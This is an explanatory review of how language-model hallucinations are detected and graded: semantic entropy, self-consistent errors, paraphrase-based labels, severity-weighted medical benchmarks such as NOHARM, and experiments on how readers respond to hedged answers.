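semantic entropy = −sum over groups of *p* × ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability of a group. The main version calculates *p* from the model's token probabilities. A simpler version uses the share of the ten answers that fall in the group, which works about as well and needs only the text of the answers. If six answers are "G12D" and four are "G12C", the semantic entropy is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.67. The table shows other cases.

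| Ten answers about sotorasib's target | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| "G12C" in ten different wordings | 0 |
| Nine "G12D", one "G12C" | 0.33 |
| Six "G12D", four "G12C" | 0.67 |
| Ten different proteins | 2.30 |
| "G12D" ten times | 0 |

The top row shows why the grouping matters, since a measure based on the exact words would give a false alarm. The bottom row shows an error the method cannot detect, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets the same score as one that is always right.

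The method can also group answers wrongly. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave "1998" while others gave "1 October 1998". The method groups answers together only if each implies the other, and the year alone doesn't imply the full date. It therefore put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

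Longer texts need an extra stage, because two biographies of the same person can differ just by covering different parts of their life. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the average entropy across its questions.

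Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.790. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698, and entropy based on exact wording scored 0.691. The test counted wrong answers of every kind, including consistent errors that semantic entropy can't detect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. That is reasonable, but they never measured confabulations separately from other errors.

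The result may not carry over to other tests. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own set of questions, not far above chance. Combining it with 30 other signals raised the AUROC to 0.825 in the best run. *BEACON* introduces this combined method, so its authors had a reason to choose questions that show the need for it.

### The consistently wrong answer

Consistent errors are common enough to matter. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) sampled ten answers to each question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For about 12% of its hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. Semantic entropy would probably miss a larger share, since the answers for other hallucinations likely differed only in wording. The paper's remedy is to train the model to vary its answers more when it is unsure.

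Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these errors in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which was usually worse than chance. Much of this follows from the definition, because self-consistent errors have no variation in meaning, while right answers vary a little and so tend to have higher entropy.

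The results for other methods are more informative, because the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't guarantee that those methods will fail. A classifier that uses the model's internal states also did worse on self-consistent errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC on science questions was 0.79, compared with 0.92 on errors that varied. So self-consistent errors look more like right answers in the model's internal states as well as in its sampled answers.

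Tan and colleagues also compared nine models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. In larger models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer, while self-consistent errors were about as frequent or slightly more so. If this pattern holds for still larger models, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of the remaining errors. That share also depends on how the answers are sampled. Tan and colleagues used a setting that produces less variety than Farquhar and colleagues' setting, so some of the errors they classed as self-consistent might have varied under the original method.

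A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, because models seldom share them. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. Adding a classifier that used another model's internal states improved detection of these errors in all four models.

### The rephrasing test

Kim and colleagues define confabulation by its persistence, which semantic entropy can't detect. The Oxford researcher Yarin Gal co-wrote both their paper and the one by Farquhar and colleagues, which gives the other definition.

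Their test starts with a question that the model has answered wrongly. They ask it again in up to 30 paraphrases that add no hints, with three different instructions (such as to give a concise answer without explanation) and five settings for how the model picks its words. Together these make up to 450 combinations. The question then gets one of three labels:

- **Semantic illusion:** the model gets it right at least once.
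- **Expressed uncertainty:** the model never gets it right, but at least once it declines to answer or says that it is unsure.
- **Confabulation:** the model gives a wrong answer every time and never expresses doubt.

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know that the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues argue that a model also has the knowledge it needs if it answers the same question correctly when it is worded differently, so a change of prompt may fix the error. Fixing a confabulation probably requires new information, from a search or further training.

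They applied the test to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using trivia questions and questions from SimpleQA. They then repeated the labelling with a fourth instruction, which told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The table shows how they labelled the wrong answers using ten variants of each question.

| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
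| Three that ask only for an answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| The same three, plus one that invites "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of the errors, but a single "I don't know" is enough to change the label, so the drop doesn't show that inviting a model to admit ignorance removes nearly all its confabulations. If a model gives that reply to one in ten of the prompts that invite it, it has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent tries. A user who added the invitation to a single prompt could still get a confident wrong answer most of the time.

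The semantic illusion label has a similar weakness, because a question gets it if the model answers even one paraphrase correctly. On the typical question with this label, Gemma was right on 17% of the paraphrases and Llama on 13% (about five and four out of 30). Some of those right answers may be lucky guesses. A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly on each try would have a 96% chance of being right at least once in 30 independent tries. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases didn't add information that made the right answer more likely, but that check doesn't rule out luck. Rephrasing also wouldn't help a user much in practice, since the user would see several wrong answers for each right one and couldn't tell which was right.

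Adding paraphrases can change a wrong answer's label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the researchers describe the confabulation rate as an upper bound. About ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as all 30, which makes the test practical for other researchers.

### What existing detectors find

Kim and colleagues used their labels to re-examine 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven of the detectors rely on an estimate of uncertainty, and the next table gives their average results. The hallucination score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the detector rates the answer as more likely to be a hallucination.

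| Labelling | Result | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the invitation | Hallucination score | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| | Errors missed | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| With the invitation | Hallucination score | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| | Errors missed | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

The detectors gave their highest scores to expressed uncertainty, which this definition does not count as hallucination. After the invitation, they missed half of the remaining confabulations. The researchers conclude that a detector can score well in a published test mainly by finding questions on which the model would express uncertainty.

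The rise from 34% to 50% came from the invitation changing the labels, not from the detectors getting worse. The detectors received only the original questions, without the paraphrases or the extra instruction. Most of the former confabulations moved to the expressed uncertainty column, and those that stayed were the hardest to detect. The 50% is an average over seven methods whose results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points.

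Out of 100 wrong answers, about 4 would be confabulations, and the detectors would miss 2 of them. They would also miss about 23 of the 64 semantic illusions. Improving the detection of semantic illusions would therefore catch more errors, even though the miss rate for confabulations is higher.

The two kinds of error differ more clearly when a method tries to correct the answer. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 2–4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge did best on confabulations, correcting about 20%. Adding information therefore isn't enough on its own, possibly because it often doesn't include the missing fact.

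The best signal also depended on the type of error. Detectors that use the wording were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding confabulations, which contain no hedging. Among the uncertainty-based methods, detectors that use internal states were best at finding confabulations. Methods that compare repeated answers corrected the most semantic illusions. These comparisons are tentative because some groups contain only two or three methods and both models are small.

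Retrieval, which means looking up information and adding it to the prompt, is a common remedy for hallucination. The audit found that 15% of the 91 papers concluded that models needed outside knowledge or further training, but most of those papers had not tested whether a different wording would fix the errors. Kim and colleagues recommend trying a different wording first because it costs less.

### The same error under both tests

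The sotorasib example gets different labels from the two definitions. Suppose that the model's original answer is wrong in each of these cases:

| What the model writes | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes "G12D", sometimes "G12C" | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| "G12D" every time, in every wording | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| "G12D" every time in the original wording, but "G12C" in one paraphrase | Not a confabulation | Semantic illusion |
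| A different wrong protein each time, in every wording | Confabulation | Confabulation |

Farquhar and colleagues identify confabulations by answers that vary, whereas Kim and colleagues identify them by failure that persists. An error meets both definitions only when the model is always wrong but keeps changing its answer. Kim and colleagues would classify the case that Farquhar and colleagues use to explain confabulation as a semantic illusion, and their own typical confabulation is an error that Farquhar and colleagues exclude. A claim that a product "detects confabulations" is therefore uninformative unless it includes the definition.

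Neither symptom proves that the model lacks the fact. A model that alternates between "G12C" and "G12D" may have learned the right answer only weakly. A model that always writes "G12D" may be repeating an error from a faulty web page rather than inventing an answer, or it may have no information about the drug and favour the more familiar name. Asking the question repeatedly can't distinguish these causes. That would require evidence about the training data, which most companies don't publish.

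An evaluator can still use both tests, since they suggest different remedies. If the answers vary, the system can use high semantic entropy as a trigger to warn the user or run a search. If the answer is consistently wrong in every wording, checking it against another model or an outside source is more promising.

### Labels for questions, not answers

Kim and colleagues label a question by how the model responds to many prompts, but a user usually sees one answer to one prompt. A user might read the confident false statement "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D". If the model answered "I don't know" to one paraphrase that the user never saw, and never gave the right answer to any prompt, the question would count as expressed uncertainty even though the user got no warning.

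The published figures imply that this happened often. The invitation raised the share of errors labelled expressed uncertainty from 2% to 32%. Extra prompts can't remove the semantic illusion label, because the model has already given a right answer, so the additional 30 points must have come from confabulations. By definition, the model had answered those questions wrongly and without hedging under every earlier prompt, so the original answer was a confident error for about 30 of every 32 questions in the expressed uncertainty group.

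This weakens the criticism of the detectors. Kim and colleagues count a high hallucination score for expressed uncertainty as a failure, because an answer that expresses uncertainty isn't a hallucination. But the detectors scored the original answers, most of which expressed no uncertainty. A detector that flagged "G12D" caught a confident false statement, as a user would want. The high scores suggest that detectors are best at finding confident errors on questions where the model would express uncertainty if prompted to.

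Semantic entropy also describes the question more than any single answer. If a model writes "G12D" six times and "G12C" four times, the entropy is 0.67 whichever answer the user sees, so a user who saw the right one would get the same warning. To describe what a user read, an evaluator has to record whether that answer was wrong and whether it was hedged, and record the results of any repeated or rephrased questions separately.

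## When is an error harmless, and when is it dangerous?

An error is dangerous when someone is likely to act on it and serious harm would follow. An answer can be wrong and unhedged and still do no damage. Roughly,

expected harm = P(someone acts on the error) × harm if they do

Four questions help estimate how much harm an error would do and how likely someone is to act on it. The harm depends on how much the error changes the meaning and what would happen if someone relied on it. The chance that someone acts on it depends on whether the text warns of doubt and whether the reader could catch the mistake. Whether the model lacked the fact or merely slipped matters to an engineer but doesn't change the harm. The table applies these questions to four invented errors.

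| Error | Change in meaning | Result if someone acts on it | Warning in the text | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An author's middle initial is B instead of D | Almost none | A slower library search | None | Low |
| "I think the bridge opened in 1931" (it was 1934) | Small | A wrong date in an essay | Yes | Good, since the hedge invites a check |
| A legal brief cites a court case that never existed | Large | The argument loses its support, and the lawyer may face penalties | None | Good if anyone looks up the case |
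| "Give 10 mg" when the right dose is 1 mg | Large | Serious injury or death | None | Depends on how well the reader knows the drug |

The wrong initial and the wrong dose are stated with equal confidence, so tone alone doesn't separate a trivial error from a deadly one. How serious an error is also depends on how people use the text. A wrong initial in a hospital's system could bring up another patient's record, and a hedged date could be the deadline for filing a lawsuit.

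The danger of an error also depends on the user. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) scores the severity of possible harm from 1 to 7, and separately scores how likely a particular user is to suffer it. Advice to take on a large debt gets a 7 for likelihood if the user has no income.

Some scales mix these questions together. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) grades errors from 0 to 4 because an ordinary error rate counts a wrong date and an invented court ruling equally. Its top grade is for invented information that a model states confidently, so a confidently invented minor poet could get a higher grade than a wrong dose for a real drug.

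### How NOHARM grades medical advice

Medicine has the most developed severity scales. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) presents a benchmark built from 100 cases in which a doctor wrote to a Stanford specialist for advice. It lists 4,249 actions that a doctor might plausibly take across these cases. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9.

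| Rating | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving it out could cause severe harm | 24 |
| 8 | Leaving it out could cause moderate harm | 8 |
| 7 | Leaving it out could cause mild harm | 1 |
| 4–6 | Uncertain, or benefit and harm are about equal | 1/3 |
| 3 | Doing it could cause mild harm | 1 |
| 2 | Doing it could cause moderate harm | 8 |
| 1 | Doing it could cause severe harm | 24 |

An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe; otherwise it drops to a lower tier. An error of commission is recommending a harmful action, such as prescribing opioids for the pain of a simple urinary infection, and an error of omission is leaving out a necessary one, such as a urine test.

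The model being tested writes its advice freely, and other language models work out which of the listed actions it recommended. The main score combines two shares, both calculated with the weights in the table:

precision = weight of appropriate actions recommended ÷ weight of all listed actions recommended

recall = weight of appropriate actions recommended ÷ weight of all appropriate actions

The severity-weighted F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose a case has ten appropriate actions. Leaving out any of the first two would cause severe harm, any of the next three moderate harm, and any of the last five mild harm. Their total weight is 2 × 24 + 3 × 8 + 5 × 1 = 77. Two systems, X and Y, each leave out two of the ten and recommend one harmful action.

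| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate actions left out | Two mild | One severe, one mild |
| Harmful action recommended | One mild | One moderate |
| F1 without weights | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Weighted precision | 75 ÷ 76 = 0.99 | 52 ÷ 60 = 0.87 |
| Weighted recall | 75 ÷ 77 = 0.97 | 52 ÷ 77 = 0.68 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.98 | 0.76 |

Each system made three errors, and only the weights reveal that Y's were far worse.

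### What NOHARM found

The latest version of the study focuses on 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Most were tested in May and June 2026. Following the advice could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools did better than the general models. Every model did worse when the researchers changed details of a case that should not have affected the advice.

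Wu and colleagues compared these systems with an imaginary one that recommends nothing. The imaginary system could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model tested. It would have had a perfect score on a test that counted only errors of commission, much as a model that refuses every question can have a hallucination rate of zero.

The researchers also ran a randomized trial in which 101 generalist doctors wrote plans for six cases each. Doctors scored higher with access to GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources. But they still scored below the leading models working alone, and they often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 gave them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors' actual plans and the model's.

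These figures describe potential harm, since nobody acted on the advice and recorded what happened to patients. The grading is also strict about omissions, often giving no credit to an answer that implies an action without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the question. Omissions may therefore account for less than 80% of the real danger.

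Errors were milder in answers to routine questions from patients. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* found factual errors in 16 of 120 answers from five recent models. Eleven were of low severity, five were moderate and none were severe. In *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, a study of questions about a hip disease, every safety problem was a minor omission. Such samples are too small to rule out rare severe errors. Finding none in 120 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%.

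### What justifies the weights?

NOHARM's weights make one severe error count as much as three moderate ones or 24 mild ones. Wu and colleagues tried many combinations and chose the lowest weights at which small changes hardly altered the ranking of the models. They didn't derive the ratios from injuries to patients.

That is a sensible way to keep a leaderboard from depending on an arbitrary choice, but a stable ranking can still be based on the wrong values. Suppose one system leaves out four actions of moderate importance, with a total weight of 32, and another leaves out a single severe one, with a weight of 24. The second system gets the better score, but the first would if the severe weight were 40. Someone has to decide how many lesser injuries are as bad as one grave injury, because statistics about rankings can't determine that.

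*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models on questions about images, uses much flatter weights than NOHARM. It weights each question by a risk level from 1 to 5, so the riskiest questions count only five times as much as the safest. A reader who distrusts NOHARM's weights can look instead at the share of cases with potential for severe harm, which depends on the doctors' ratings but not on the ratio of 1 to 8 to 24.

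### Dangerous errors that leave the score unchanged

Weights are useful only if the grading detects the error. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Rubrics Fail*. They took medical answers from o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025, and had another model insert one error into each without otherwise changing the text. There were 13 types of error, including wrong doses, missed drug interactions and advice to wait when the patient needed urgent care.

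The researchers scored both versions on the medical benchmarks HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. Each uses a rubric, which is a list of things a good answer should include or avoid. The most common result on all three was a tie, meaning the inserted error did not change the score.

On HealthBench, the AUROC was 0.599, so the original beat the altered version only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost. On HealthBench Professional, the AUROC was close to chance. That benchmark's rubrics have about two criteria per question, compared with about 11 on HealthBench, so they cover fewer of the facts an error might change.

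On HealthBench, the original answer won most of the comparisons for only three of the 13 types of error. Wrong doses and wrong thresholds, such as an incorrect blood pressure target, were among the errors the rubrics detected least well, although the clinicians who reviewed a sample all agreed that these errors could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. In the paper's main example, a dose a hundred times too high leaves the score unchanged. A rubric writer can predict that a good answer will send a patient with chest pain to hospital, but can't list every wrong number an answer might contain.

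NOHARM may have a similar weakness. An answer that names the right drug but gives a different dose gets half credit for that action. Half credit is reasonable for a slightly low dose but far too generous for a tenfold overdose, unless the list for that case includes the overdose as a harmful action.

Looking up each claim detects many of the errors that rubrics miss. Farrow and colleagues ran a program on 380 pairs with tied scores that splits each answer into claims and searches for evidence on each one. The program flagged about 78% of the inserted errors. But it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and because nobody had checked those answers for mistakes, we don't know how many of these flags were false alarms.

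A model wrote all the inserted errors, and they may be easier or harder to detect than the errors models make on their own. The study therefore shows that high-scoring answers can contain dangerous errors, but it does not show how often they do.

### Do clinicians agree on severity?

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) used a simpler scale with two grades in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had doctors check 450 GPT-4 summaries of medical consultations, and called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. This kind of grading is uncommon. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, which found that only one study analysed the harm errors might cause.

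| | Sentences affected | Major | Share major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations in the summaries | 191 of 12,999 | 84 | 44% |
| Omissions from the consultations | 1,712 of 49,590 | 286 | 17% |

Asgari and colleagues stress that an individual hallucination was much more likely to be major than an individual omission, but the summaries contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

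They then graded the major errors on a five-level scale based on the rules for medical devices. The scale also considers how many people an error could affect, so one that could cause several deaths ranks above one that could cause a single death. This suits software, because the same fault can recur in thousands of patients' notes.

Two doctors reviewed each summary, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Reviewers often disagreed in the study of inserted errors, which used the same criterion. In that study, twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors and medical students, judged 117 pairs of answers, with two reviewers for each pair. They said that the error could change diagnosis or treatment in 80% of their reviews. The two reviewers agreed on 69% of the pairs, about what would be expected (68%) if each had said "yes" at random 80% of the time.

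Reviewers disagreed mostly about four types of error: invented evidence, overconfidence, unsupported extra diagnoses and unnecessary urgency. Without those, agreement rose to 84%. Reviewers can evidently recognise the danger of a wrong dose, but they find it harder to judge an error that makes a correct recommendation sound too certain.

The World Health Organization (WHO) harm classes offer a finer scale. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) uses them to sort bad recommendations into those that could cause mild, moderate or severe harm, or death. NOHARM also uses WHO definitions but has no separate grade for death, so a potentially fatal error counts the same as any other severe one.

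Wu and colleagues report 95.5% agreement among their raters on appropriate and inappropriate actions. But they count three ratings as agreeing if they lie within a three-point range, so ratings of 7, 8 and 9 agree even though their weights are 1, 8 and 24. The figure is good evidence that doctors agree on whether a patient should have a treatment, but weaker evidence that they agree on how bad it would be to omit it. The rule that severe ratings must be unanimous reduces this problem but places some severe errors in the moderate tier.

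Safety seems to be harder to judge than other qualities. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study from Nigeria, clinicians agreed less about the safety of advice than about anything else they rated. Their kappa was between 0.44 and 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Are confident errors the dangerous ones?

Researchers who count only confident errors as hallucinations argue that such errors give the reader no reason to check. The argument is sound, but it concerns only the chance that someone acts on an error, and the harm that follows depends on the content of the error.

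"The dose is probably 10 mg" can injure a patient as badly as "The dose is 10 mg" if a nurse gives that dose. The hedge makes the nurse less likely to give it, but she still might. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), an experiment outside medicine, hedging all the wrong statements and no others cut the share of wrong statements that people accepted from 59% to 34%. As an illustration, if the same rates held in a clinic and NOHARM's weights measured real harm, a hedged severe error would have an expected harm of 0.34 × 24 = 8.2, compared with 0.59 × 8 = 4.7 for a confident moderate error, so the hedged error would be more dangerous.

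In one NOHARM case, a risky plan came with cautious wording. A woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion and wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro called "a cautious re-challenge" reasonable and recommended giving the drug again, more slowly and with other medicines to reduce the reaction. It also advised warning her of a high risk that the next reaction would be worse. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

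Omissions are a bigger problem for the claim because there is no statement to hedge, for example when an answer fails to recommend sending a patient to hospital. Most of NOHARM's severe errors were omissions, so a search for confident false statements would miss them. A blanket warning that the advice may be incomplete wouldn't show the doctor which answers had left something out.

Many dangerous errors are confident. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could lead to meaningful harm. The models chose a harmful option 12.0% of the time when they answered without looking anything up. In 8.0% of cases, they also gave consistent answers when asked repeatedly, with a confidence score of at least 0.80.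 The researchers call this "dangerous overconfidence".

About two thirds of the harmful errors were therefore confident by this measure. The other third could do just as much harm to a patient whose doctor saw only one answer. Confidence was also a poor warning sign, averaging 88% for harmful errors and 95% for correct answers. Better accuracy did not guarantee fewer confident, harmful errors either. When the models received a report from a multi-step search instead of the results of a simple search, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.1%, but dangerous overconfidence rose from 5.7% to 8.0%.

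Repeated answers were more useful in a different setting. For each of 61 published cases, Lopez and colleagues showed 21 versions of eight models a flawed plan from an imaginary inexperienced doctor. Over 20 runs, the models repeated an average of 32% of the plan's potentially fatal steps, but only 5% of those steps appeared in more than half of the runs. Keeping only the steps that a model recommended in most runs would have removed most of the fatal ones. These errors came from the doctor's plan, which may be why they were less stable than the models' own mistakes about radiology.

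### Scores that combine severity and confidence

Some published scores combine potential harm and confidence, in different ways. *Dangerous overconfidence* requires a wrong answer, potential harm and high confidence, but it estimates confidence from repeated answers and ignores their wording.

*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) does take wording into account. It counts a definite medical claim with no hedge nearby as an overconfident assertion, and grades it from 1 for a harmless topic to 5 for confident reassurance about a possible emergency. Even a true claim can count. "Migraines last 4–72 hours" is a low-grade overconfident assertion, although it matches the usual medical definition. Hedged claims fall outside this category however dangerous they are, so the evaluation needs separate categories for advice that plays down a symptom or gives a risky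 dose.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) assigns weights to risky phrases, and gives a change of dose a higher weight than a mention of a drug. It searches for the phrases without checking whether the advice is correct, so a correct change of dose and a deadly one can get the same score.

| Score | Must the answer be wrong? | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOHARM | Yes, by omission or commission | Mild, moderate or severe | Not scored |
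| Dangerous overconfidence | Yes | Harmful or not | Agreement between repeated answers |
| Overconfident assertion | No | 1 to 5 | Absence of a hedge |
| ERRORQUAKE | Yes | 0 to 4 | Part of the top severity grade |

An evaluator could instead add severity to the Brier score, but the obvious way of doing so fails. Suppose each wrong answer's penalty is multiplied by a severity weight *w*, while right answers keep their normal penalty. A model with a probability *p* of being right that reports *q* then has

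expected penalty = *p*(1 − *q*)² + *w*(1 − *p*)*q*²

This is lowest when *q* = *p* ÷ [*p* + *w*(1 − *p*)]. With a 70% chance of being right and a weight of 24, the best-scoring report is about 9%. The score is no longer proper, because it rewards a model for understating its chance of being right on the most serious questions.

The remedy is to set a weight for each question in advance, based on how much harm a mistake could do, and apply it whether the answer is right or wrong. Because the weight multiplies the whole penalty, stating 70% confidence again gives the best expected score when the answer has a 70% chance of being right. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* also attaches its risk levels to questions, but doesn't use them to score confidence. A severity-weighted Brier score would still need a separate count of omissions, because omitted advice has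 no stated confidence to score.

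## Do readers notice the difference?

Readers notice hedges and trust hedged answers less, but they are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones in ordinary chatbot prose. Whether hedges improve people's decisions depends on which answers are hedged and whether the reader has another source to consult.

### What the experiments measure

Researchers can measure a reader's response in several ways. Terranova and colleagues asked readers how likely the model seemed to think its answer was correct, and told them to ignore whether they knew it to be right. Other researchers ask readers how likely they think the answer is to be right, whether they would use it or look it up, or what their own final answer is. These measures can give different results because a reader may recognise that a sentence sounds certain without believing it, or may doubt an answer and use it anyway to save time.

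A reader who has to accept or reject an answer can go wrong in two ways:

overreliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown

underreliance = right answers rejected ÷ right answers shown

How often readers agree with a chatbot is a poor measure of how well they judge its answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 70 of them right, and readers accept 60 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Overreliance, the share of wrong answers accepted, is 20 ÷ 30, or 67%. Underreliance, the share of right answers rejected, is 10 ÷ 70, or 14%. Readers who accepted all 70 right answers and 10 wrong ones would also agree with the chatbot 80% of the time, but would make a third as many mistakes. Agreement also includes cases where people would have reached the same answer unaided, so a careful experiment needs a group that never sees the chatbot.

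### The model's confidence and the reader's

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared readers' confidence in models' answers with the models' own probabilities. In their first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right without seeing the model's own probability. For multiple-choice exam questions, the researchers used the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

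The researchers were interested in two differences:

calibration gap = readers' ECE − model's ECE

discrimination gap = model's AUROC − readers' AUROC

The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, which changed the wording of the explanations.

| Model and questions | Measure | Model's own probabilities | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence |
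|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| | AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| | AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| | AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, while readers of the ordinary explanations did only slightly better than chance. The calibration gap was 0.160 for GPT-3.5 and 0.024 for GPT-4o mini (which the paper mostly calls GPT-4o). But GPT-4o mini had the largest discrimination gap, 0.188, so comparing only the ECEs would wrongly suggest that its readers judged its answers about as well as the model did.

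Readers were probably more overconfident in this study than they would be in everyday use. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. GPT-4o mini got 85% right on the larger sample they drew from, so a reader who expected its usual performance would have trusted it too much. The choice of questions doesn't explain the discrimination gap, because the models' probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than readers did on the same questions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers than people who didn't.

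### Longer answers seem more reliable

In the second experiment, a different group of 179 people read explanations in which the model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Each explanation came in a long version, a short version and a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the bare statements had about nine.

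Readers had the least confidence in answers worded "not sure" and the most in those worded "sure". They also had more confidence in longer explanations, even though the extra length did not help them find the errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare ones. Both are close to chance because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence, so the hedges carried no information.

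Methods that convert hedges into numbers can miss the effect of length. An evaluator who looks only at the hedge would give a nine-word answer and a 115-word answer with the same hedge equal confidence, although readers believe the long one more. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that readers used length as a shallow cue. They also suspect that training on human preferences contributes to the problem, since people tend to prefer detailed explanations.

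### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The researchers then used their existing ratings to estimate what would happen if "not sure" appeared only when the model's own probability was low. They kept the ratings in which the wording matched the model's confidence and discarded the rest. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as a match up to a probability of 65%, "somewhat sure" from 65% to 75%, and "sure" above 75%.

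Both gaps narrowed for all three models. With GPT-4o mini, the readers' ECE fell below the model's. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUROC for GPT-3.5's readers was 0.649 instead of 0.694, so a little over half of the improvement remained. The results were similar in a further experiment with 81 people, in which the researchers had GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 reword their ordinary explanations to sound either more sure or less sure.

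Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge its answers, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Readers can learn from a hedge that they need a better answer, but these readers had only their own knowledge to find one.

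### "I'm not sure, but..."

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a September 2023 experiment in which 404 people in the US answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and were allowed to use the internet. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional search engine. The researchers based it on real answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half of the answers it gave were wrong.

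One group saw no hedges. For a second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and for a third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers varied at random which answers had a hedge.

| Group | Agreed with the system | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
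| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No system | 58.4% | 74.2% |

People without the system did best. About 93% of them searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged answers. Yet the two groups were about equally sure of their final answers, at 4.2 and 4.3 on a five-point scale, so the people the system misled didn't notice. On questions the system got wrong, overreliance among those who saw unhedged answers was 67%. But 35% of people without the system made the same mistakes, so the system added about 32 percentage points.

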